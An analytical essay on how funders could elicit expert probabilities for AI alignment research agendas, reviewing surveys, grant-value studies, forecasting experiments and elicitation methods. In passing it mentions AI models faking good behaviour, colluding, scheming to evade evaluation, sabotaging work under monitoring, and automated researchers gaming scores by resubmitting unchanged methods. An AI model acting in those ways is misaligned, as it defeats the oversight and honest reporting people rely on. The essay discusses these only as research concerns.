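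That information may be of little use near the cut-off, where the hard decisions are. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing productive projects from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible, because reviewers can separate good proposals from mediocre ones without being able to tell which of two good ones is better.

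Both studies cover only funded proposals, so a brilliant idea that reviewers rejected had no grant publications to count. Citations are also a weak measure of payoff, since a paper can be cited often without leading to a treatment.

### Predicting the effect of more money

Almost nobody has tested whether experts can predict what additional research funding would achieve. Suppose the battery engineer says a project has a 20% chance of success with a grant and a 10% chance without one. If the funder pays for the project and it fails, that outcome is compatible with both figures. Even if the funder paid for 100 such projects and 20 succeeded, she would have good evidence for the 20% figure but none for the 10% figure, because no one would have seen what happened to those projects without the money.

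The energy surveys have the same problem. An expert might have expected solar power to cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030 with low research spending and 8 cents with high spending. If the cost turns out to be 4 cents, she was much too pessimistic about the level, but she may still have been right that extra research lowers the cost by 20%. She could also have forecast the cost correctly but misjudged the effect of research. The comparisons with 2019 costs therefore don't show whether the experts estimated the returns on research well, and the wind surveys didn't ask about different research budgets.

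Statistical models don't solve this either. Under Moore's law, costs fall with time regardless of spending. Wright's law uses production, which Way and colleagues say is related to falling costs but doesn't directly cause them. They left out models that include research spending because the data are limited and nobody has tested those models properly. A funder can check an expert's cost forecast against past trends, but she needs another way to estimate what an extra $100 million would buy.

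Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a grant by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise be similar. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) did this for the National Institutes of Health in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason for the small effect is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Looking only at the funded researchers' output would have greatly overestimated what the grants achieved.

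A funder could test how well experts predict the effect of funding by drawing lots among proposals of similar quality, funding the winners, and comparing both groups' outcomes with the experts' predictions. The funder would have to record the predictions beforehand and follow the losers as well, including any who found other funding. The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study made similar predictions about how much harder people would work for more pay, but that experiment took minutes and had thousands of participants. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, a funder would need about 200 projects in each group. This would still test only the experts' average prediction, not whether they knew which projects the money would help most.

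## What AI safety researchers have been asked, and how well AI experts predict

AI safety researchers have rated research areas, ranked priorities and compared past grants. Their answers show which work they favour, but most are ratings instead of probabilities, so a funder couldn't enter them in a portfolio model.

### The IAPS survey

The broadest survey comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew, and 53 did. Earlier surveys covered governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety, and O'Brien and colleagues knew of none that ranked technical areas.

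The respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are some of the results:

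| Rank | Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 12 | Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
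| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 76 | Theory of how training finds its solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows. Iterated distillation and amplification means training AI systems in steps, where each system helps people supervise the next.

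The published list of the 15 most promising areas is supposed to include only those that average at least 4 on both statements. Two of them average below 4 on tractability: understanding how language models reason (3.5) and safety in interactions between several AI agents (3.86). Removing them would not change the top ten.

### Why promise is not expected value

The tractability statement specifies a budget and a deadline, as a good question about a success probability would. But it has no clear endpoint, because two experts could disagree about which advances are "significant". A rating of 4 could also mean either that an expert is fairly confident of a large advance or that they are certain of a small one.

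The expected benefit of a $10 million grant is the increase in the chance of solving a problem, multiplied by the harm the solution would prevent. Suppose that solving problem A would remove 10% of the risk from AI, and the grant would raise the chance of solving it by one percentage point. Solving problem B would remove only 1% of the risk, but the grant would raise the chance by 20 points. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.1% if the grant goes to A and 0.2% if it goes to B. An expert could still strongly agree with both statements about both problems, giving each problem the maximum score of 25, because research can make measurable advances while a full solution remains unlikely.

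The scale also hides large differences. The top area's promise is only 4.6 times that of the bottom one, whereas in Chan and Anadon's energy model an extra dollar was worth more than 20 times as much in storage as in fossil energy. Even the order depends on how O'Brien and colleagues numbered the answers. Research into how language models reason scores 17.5, just above the 17.4 for improving evaluation methods. If they had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the scores would have been 10.0 and 10.1, reversing the order.

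Many of the averages come from very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of the top area, all giving it a 5, and four rated its tractability. If a fourth person had rated its importance as 3, its promise score would have fallen to 19.1, level with the area now in fifth place. Another 29 areas, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, had too few ratings to rank, so their absence from the ranking is not evidence that they are unpromising.

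An average can also hide disagreement. Seven respondents rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, the branch of interpretability that looks for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Their average was 3.43, but none of them chose the middle rating of 3. The published variance of 2.95 is possible only if four or five of them gave it a 4 or 5 and the rest gave it a 1 or 2. Respondents agreed much more about monitoring AI agents, where nine ratings of importance had a variance of 0.5.

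Different people rated different areas, so a high score may reflect generous raters. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and asked them to rate areas they had expertise in. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own work. Some clearly did not, since those who rated the theory of training gave it the lowest score of all. About nine in ten of those invited did not take part, and people who doubt that more money would help may have been less likely to reply. This weakens the finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements.

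O'Brien and colleagues also did not ask how success in one area depends on success in another. By their count, nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. If future AI systems behaved well only when they recognised a test, several of these areas could fail together. Their payoffs may also overlap, because two tests that detect the same danger are worth less than twice as much as one. Funding the top ten areas could therefore produce a much less varied portfolio than the list suggests.

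Finally, the importance statement assumes that somebody implements the solution. A test for dangerous abilities prevents harm only if a developer or government acts on the result. A funder would have to estimate separately how likely that is.

### A ranking of AI security priorities

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, paid more attention to the difficulty of the work. They came mainly from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research institute RAND. At a workshop, 14 participants from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible priorities. Seven other experts then judged how hard each would be to carry out. The researchers combined importance, effort and the amount of existing work into a cost-effectiveness score. These were the top five on each list:

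| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Shared hub for security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Standards for the most demanding simulated attacks |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents have permission to do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects models while they run | Risk management framework for AI agents |
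| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Analysis of how AI could attack the systems it runs on |

Only information sharing and the risk management framework made the top ten on both lists. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The IAPS respondents similarly rated confidential computing, the protective hardware in fourth place, at 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability.

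The gap between the lists shows why a funder shouldn't use importance alone to divide a budget. But "cost" here means effort in a broad sense, including the difficulty of coordinating organisations, so a funder can't use it to tell whether a priority needs $1 million or $100 million. The score also leaves out the probability of success, and many of the priorities are policies or shared services rather than research projects.

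Irregular helped to design the interviews and workshop, and has a commercial interest in the results because it sells simulated attacks and security audits, which are both among the priorities. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations. The conflict is a reason to repeat the exercise with different organisers, though it doesn't prove bias, since the ratings came from the workshop participants.

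Other experts have listed priorities by subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems, among other areas. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the previous edition did not rank its research directions. An unranked list can help a funder avoid overlooking an area, but not choose between areas.

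### Comparing the value of past grants

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to estimate the relative values of nine grants made by Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. The researchers were to count only the value that would not have existed without the money, which is how a portfolio model should define a payoff.

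Each participant was meant to use two methods. In one, they compared grants in pairs. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A participant's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap, so at least one must have been wrong. This inconsistency is worse than the disagreement between energy experts because the conflicting estimates came from the same person.

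Participants who had used both methods then saw their two sets of estimates side by side and gave their best guesses. One of them gave 71% of the total value to a single grant for research on AI policy at Oxford University. When values are this uneven, an error in one estimate can matter more than errors in all the others. The group later discussed the grants for an hour, and the participants then made new estimates by dividing about 100 points of value among the grants. The new ranges mostly overlapped, but one participant's range for one grant was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other. Sempere considers the convergence only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also have produced it.

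For the recipient of the Oxford grant, a policy research centre called GovAI, he also tried a chain of probabilities. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, before 2030. If so, there was a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and if it did, a 90% chance that the company DeepMind would build it. In that case, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The reduction in the risk of catastrophe is:

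0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0016

This is 0.16%, but Sempere reports 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 0.52%. The ranges he lists give an average of about 0.05%, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. With both figures corrected, moving to ranges lowers the estimate by a factor of three instead of raising it by a factor of six.

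Readers can find these mistakes because Sempere published every step. He recommends explicit chains for important decisions partly because others can examine and challenge them. A single rating of GovAI's value could have contained an equally large error without anyone noticing.

Some funders already use numerical estimates to make grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund bases its recommendations on estimates of marginal utility, the value of giving more money to each organisation. A funder needs this value to move money between projects, but each estimate combines the chance of success with the payoff, and a portfolio model needs the two separately to measure risk. None of these ratings or grant comparisons gives the chance that a technical research agenda will succeed.

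AI experts have answered conditional questions on other subjects. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). Eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, predicted how AI progress might accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Similar questions about research agendas could use a budget as the condition.

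### Guessing which research idea works better

Studies of AI researchers' predictions come closer to testing whether they could supply useful probabilities. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The ideas and results came from published papers, but the descriptions left out the results.

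Twenty-five experts in language processing, five on each of five topics, judged 45 pairs and spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as tossing a coin. With only 45 pairs, the experts' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had some ability that the test was too small to detect.

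Taking the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%. But Wen and colleagues chose the best experts using the same 45 pairs, so this figure includes luck. If five people answered nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them would get 69% right on average. Agreement was also low. Individual experts matched their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for groups of five people tossing coins.

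A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding relevant papers did better than the experts. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585, so the 45 were probably harder than average, and the experts might have done better on a typical sample. Without this training, the leading models that Wen and colleagues tested were close to chance. The trained system also got 63.6% of 33 unpublished pairs right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

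*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with smaller models, training models with eight billion parameters to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark. Even an accurate model of this kind only ranks the two ideas and doesn't give the probability that either will achieve a funder's goal.

Alignment was one of the five topics in the expert test, but each topic had only 6 to 12 pairs, too few to support a separate conclusion about alignment. The question was also narrower than the one a funder faces. A benchmark can show which of two methods makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but not whether a whole agenda would keep a much more capable system safe. The experts' poor result is a reason to be cautious about confident judgements of individual projects, but it doesn't show that experts would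 do equally badly when comparing broad agendas, where the differences may be larger.

### Judging ideas before and after the research

Nine minutes isn't long to judge an idea, and published ideas may be unusually hard to tell apart because all of them seemed worth testing. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with reviewers' scores for 43 research ideas, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system. They assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out. New reviewers then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas had come from.

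| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness before the research | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness after the research | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall score before | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall score after | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Correlation between effectiveness scores before and after | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Correlation between overall scores before and after | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ideas, but the AI ideas scored lower on average after researchers tried both. That difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, which is much harder to explain by chance.

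The weak correlations are more worrying for a funder than the drop, because she can correct for a uniform drop but not for a poor ranking. The early scores were poor predictors of which ideas would do well, even among those from the same source. The oncologists who forecast clinical trials had the same problem.

However, the samples are small. With 19 human ideas, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation above 0.4. Differences between reviewers also hide real predictive ability by lowering the measured correlation. If they accounted for half of the variance in each set of scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

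Si and colleagues' analysis of the comments suggests one reason for the errors. Before the research, some reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be, so they estimated the payoff given success without considering the chance of success. Reviewers of the finished projects focused much more on the results, weak comparisons and high computing costs. Asking separately about probability and payoff might have improved the early judgements, although the study did not test this.

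Only six of the 43 ideas concerned safety. All 43 were new ways of prompting language models (changing the instructions a model receives), and researchers could test them within three months. Longer projects are probably harder to predict, because plans and circumstances have more time to change. But a funder can revise her estimates as a long project produces early results, which these reviewers didn't have.

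### Underestimating AI progress

AI experts have also been too pessimistic about how fast AI will improve, much as most energy experts were about the cost of solar power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a regular panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score by any AI system on a set of difficult programming problems would be 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

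In 2026, the Institute concluded from such results that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Its earlier research found the same error on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. These errors are not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

The programming result is also less precise than it looks. A reader commenting on the Institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the four best models at the time of the survey had solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. The advance over what AI systems could already do collectively was therefore smaller than the jump in the best model's score.

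Pessimism about AI's abilities doesn't imply pessimism about alignment research, because the panel predicted what large, well-funded companies would achieve on a published test. An alignment researcher might underestimate progress in AI and still be too optimistic about her own agenda, as the leaders of clinical trials were about their trials.

The two forecasts are connected, though, because an alignment agenda may have to succeed before AI systems reach a certain level of ability. Suppose an expert gives an agenda a 10% chance of success by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035. A funder who expects dangerous systems in 2035 will use 30%, but if they arrive in 2030, she should have used 10%, even if the expert judged the research perfectly. Faster progress in AI could also speed up the research, which would raise both figures. A funder therefore needs to know what each expert assumed about AI progress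 before comparing their success probabilities.

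## Whether alignment researchers could supply credible inputs

A funder who wanted success probabilities, payoffs and correlations for alignment agendas would have to ask for them directly. Alignment researchers are better placed to supply some of these inputs than others.

### Endpoints for alignment research

Some alignment problems already have endpoints that an outsider could check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures that public benchmarks measure. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise). The score is the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that a training method covers:

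gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 70% closes 25% of the gap to 100%. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combine the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 36% on another, its combined score is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 48%. If it closes 90% on one and nothing on the other, it scores zero. They also reject any method that makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

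"Close at least half the deception gap on these benchmarks by the end of 2029" would nearly pass the clarity test. Success is harder to define for other agendas. Scalable oversight aims to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't check, so the cases that matter most have no known answers to score against. Researchers can use a stand-in, such as having non-specialists judge questions that specialists can answer. That makes the endpoint observable, but someone still has to judge how much the stand-in resembles the real problem.

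Reaching an endpoint doesn't show that more capable systems are safe. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for those behaviours, but a developer can only do that once it knows what to look for. In Chen and colleagues' study, the best methods still worked on a benchmark not used to develop them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

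The step from a test result to safety is also usually one of several in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks in which all seven components had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

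It is therefore better to ask experts two questions: how likely the agenda is to reach its endpoint, and, if it does, how likely the result is to hold for a specified future system. One expert might say 80% and 30%, and another 30% and 80%. Both give a 24% chance of useful success, but the first expert's answers are a reason to fund more realistic tests, while the second's are a reason to fund the research itself. Only answers to the first question can be scored within a few years.

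### What success would be worth

The payoff from alignment research depends on when dangerous systems arrive, whether developers use the result, and what other research achieves. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a new method would remove a fifth of that risk, or 2 percentage points, if every developer used it in time. If there is a 50% chance that the method is ready in time and a 40% chance that developers then adopt it, the expected reduction is 0.4 points. If other research would have halved the risk anyway, the expected reduction is 0.2 points.

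Alignment researchers have no special knowledge of most of these figures, but they can help estimate what developers would give up by adopting a method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls this the "safety tax". Its extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems as capable as those of 2010, which would be safe but hardly any developer would accept. At the other extreme, training on human feedback makes a model more useful as well as better behaved, so companies already pay for it. A researcher can estimate how much slower or less capable a method would make a model. Someone who knows AI companies should then judge whether the companies would accept that.

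A funder dividing a fixed budget among alignment agendas can skip one of the hardest estimates, the total risk from AI. That risk multiplies every agenda's payoff, so doubling it from 10% to 20% leaves their ranking unchanged. She needs the figure only to decide how much to spend on alignment altogether. She still has to estimate when the danger will arrive, because early danger reduces the value of a ten-year agenda more than that of a two-year one.

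### Which methods would fail together

Dung and Mai also provide the most direct published analysis of dependence between alignment methods. Developers increasingly plan to use several methods at once, so that one may work where another fails. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together.

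The analysis covers seven methods. Two train a model on ratings, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from an AI system that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Iterated amplification, which the IAPS survey also covered, trains a model step by step.

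The table gives Dung and Mai's view of whether each condition could defeat each method:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback; weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities advance very far or suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
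| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

(Three of the "unclear" entries are places where their summary table and their text disagree: sudden advances for Scientist AI, and faked behaviour and collusion for iterated amplification.)

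AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same six conditions, so a funder who backs both is much less diversified than it seems. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, the last in the table. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

A "yes" in the table means only that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, which could be 5% or 95%, so the entries are not correlations. Correlation also depends on how likely the condition is. If everyone were certain that AI systems would collude, collusion would make several methods worse but would create no correlation between them, because there would be no uncertainty about it. The table also covers only methods in use, while a research project can fail for other reasons, such as staff leaving. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests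 on their own reasoning rather than experiments. It is mainly useful for elicitation as a ready-made list of shared assumptions to ask experts about.

### Elicitation in AI risk models and safety cases

Researchers have already used formal elicitation for a related problem, the risk that criminals will use AI in cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot based on the IDEA protocol. The researchers assumed that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating malware for a particular attack. Experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it had a language model that could solve a given security puzzle but nothing harder.

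The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven finished. The researchers excluded two of these seven because they had misunderstood the question. The remaining five were in two discussion groups. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, their final answers ranged from 33% to 60%.

Discussion brought people closer together within each group but moved the groups apart. On that puzzle, the group averages went from 52% and 34% before discussion to 58% and 33% afterwards. One group thought that a model with such skills would help criminals who lacked them. The other thought that puzzles were too tidy to be much evidence about real attacks. Alignment experts would face the same dispute over whether a test result is evidence about a future system. If they all discussed it in a single group, the funder might see only one side of the dispute.

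*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger study that followed. The researchers approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who answered in two rounds with a discussion in between. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure. A single attack scenario required 50 estimates from each person, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Alignment researchers would probably also disagree far more about the payoffs of their research than about its chances of success.

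Some experts also took much more account of disagreement than others. An expert who knows her answer is unusual should probably give a wider range. The rank correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and her distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because she overlooked the baseline.

The researchers adopted two practices that an alignment exercise could copy. They asked for the probability of each step given success in the previous one, and each run of their simulation drew all its figures from a single expert, which preserves the correlation created by disagreement between experts. But they advise against using the exact results for decisions. The expert panel judged only one of the nine scenarios. Language models playing experts estimated the other eight, and where the two could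 be compared, the models' figures for quantities were up to 70% lower than the panel's.

Barrett and colleagues simulated the whole expert panel for their safety case with 50 copies of one small language model. The panel gave eight possible objections to the case between a 19% and a 73% chance of being sustained. The lowest figure was for the objection that models scheme and evade the training meant to reveal their abilities. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the standard deviation of each figure was only four to seven percentage points. The procedure therefore gives repeatable answers, but this doesn't show how much real experts would disagree.

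### Few experts, many with a stake

If one in five invitees accepts, as in the larger cyber study, a funder would have to approach about 50 alignment researchers to get a panel of ten. Ten is enough by the usual standards of elicitation, but in such a small field the panelists may make many of the same errors, and many will work on one of the agendas they are judging.

Outside forecasters could answer some of the questions, such as when AI systems will reach a given level of capability or whether developers will adopt a costly method, and they don't need the grant. But they know less about whether a detector will work and would rely on the researchers for evidence, so using them would reduce bias from self-interest more than it would reduce shared mistakes.

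The funder might also want to ignore what people say about their own research agendas, but the calculation needs a complete set of answers from each expert. She could instead run it with and without the answers of each expert who has a stake, and worry only if the decision changes.

Conditional questions can separate the researchers' knowledge from the forecasters'. A researcher might give a project a 10% chance of success if dangerous systems arrive in 2030 and a 30% chance if they arrive in 2035. If forecasters put the chances of those dates at 40% and 60%, the project's overall chance of success is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. The funder can update this figure when the forecasters change their minds, without going back to the researcher.

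### Short-run results as seed questions

A more serious objection is that there is no long-run record to score experts against on the questions that matter most, because no alignment agenda has yet been shown to keep a vastly more capable system safe. Short-run results could at least show which experts are well calibrated about alignment experiments.

Chen and colleagues' study is a good source of such questions. They used five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as automated researchers on each failure, for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to choose its next attempt. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its results.

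The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. But the automated result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse inflates it, and the human researchers had only one attempt. The comparison shows the value of many quick trials. It doesn't test whether the 28 researchers could have predicted which ideas would work, because it compared ideas, not forecasts.

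A funder could run that test by showing a panel each method's description and the model's starting score, then asking for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of how much of the gap the method will close. Training takes half an hour, so the panel could have its results within days. Thirty ideas would give thirty seed questions, which would detect smaller differences in calibration than the ten that many panels use. The answers would be new, so nobody could look them up.

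If seed questions asked for the overall score, someone who always predicted zero would look skilful on three of the seven failures, because no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero on them. Asking about each benchmark separately would avoid this, because the zeros come partly from taking the geometric mean across benchmarks. Scores also vary from run to run, so the right answer to a seed question should be an average of several runs. Of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught, 26 consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

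Skill at predicting a half-hour experiment may not carry over to a five-year agenda. The funder could partly test whether it does by asking the experts to predict how the same methods will perform on an unseen benchmark, in a long adversarial conversation, and on a larger model. If those who forecast the quick result well also forecast these harder cases well, she would have some reason to trust them further. If not, she should stop weighting experts by their seed scores. Even a good result would apply only to problems that benchmarks can measure, which excludes much of scalable oversight.

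### Answers that go out of date

The same study illustrates how quickly the inputs can change. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers used for training, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five automated researchers for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 paid to one person for eight hours. An expert who estimated in 2024 what $10 million would achieve was probably thinking mostly of salaries. On problems with good benchmarks, the same sum may now buy many times more experiments.

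Repeating the exercise every six months would help, but conventional panels are slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite an estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. They tested panels of five simulated experts, all played by one language model. These panels can answer again whenever the evidence changes. They predicted how often various AI agents would succeed at security tasks, given the results of other agents. With the two leading models tested, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average.

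The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panels also relied heavily on the agents' identities. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predictions and results fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three benchmarks. A new alignment agenda has no such reputation for a panel to rely on. It would be safer to use simulated panels to flag answers that new evidence might change, and then ask people those questions again.

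### A feasible exercise

A first attempt could be quite small. Suppose a funder has $60 million for four agendas over three years. Each gets at least $10 million, and she can raise two of them to $20 million. The endpoints would be due by the end of 2029:

| Agenda | Endpoint | Assumptions it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | By reading models' internal activity, find 23 of 25 models that outsiders have trained to deceive, with at most one false alarm among 25 honest models | Realistic tests |
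| Monitoring | A weaker AI system catches 95% of attempts at sabotage by a stronger one, and flags under 1% of honest work | Realistic tests, no sudden jump |
| Debate | Non-specialists who judge AI debates answer 85% of a set of specialist questions correctly, compared with 60% unaided | Easier checking, no sudden jump |
| Training fixes | Close half the gap on ten alignment failures, and keep it closed after extensive further training | Realistic tests, easier checking |

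"Realistic tests" means that misbehaviour researchers create on purpose resembles misbehaviour that arises by itself. "Easier checking" means that judging advanced work remains easier than doing it. "No sudden jump" means that each generation of AI is only moderately more capable than the last. An agenda is useful if it reaches its endpoint and all its assumptions are true.

Each expert answers eleven questions, three about the assumptions and one for each agenda at each budget. Without the shared assumptions, the funder would need the eight success probabilities and six pairwise correlations, or 24 correlations if they varied with the budgets. With ten seed questions added, the exercise would take each expert a little over a day.

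The funder would want about ten experts, but three are enough to show the calculation. All these numbers are invented:

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Easier checking | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| No sudden jump | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Detectors reach endpoint ($10 million, $20 million) | 40%, 60% | 30%, 50% | 30%, 40% |
| Monitoring reaches endpoint | 60%, 70% | 50%, 60% | 50%, 70% |
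| Debate reaches endpoint | 20%, 40% | 40%, 70% | 20%, 40% |
| Training fixes reach endpoint | 70%, 80% | 60%, 70% | 70%, 80% |

The funder wants at least one useful agenda. For each expert, the analyst goes through the eight combinations of true and false assumptions, calculates the chance that every agenda fails in each, and averages the results. This treats the assumptions as independent of one another, and the endpoints as independent of the assumptions and of each other. The chances of at least one useful agenda are:

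| Agendas that get $20 million | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors and debate | 53% | 45% | 44% |
| Monitoring and debate | 49% | 44% | 46% |
| Debate and training fixes | 49% | 44% | 43% |
| Detectors and monitoring | 52% | 37% | 44% |
| Detectors and training fixes | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| Monitoring and training fixes | 48% | 35% | 43% |

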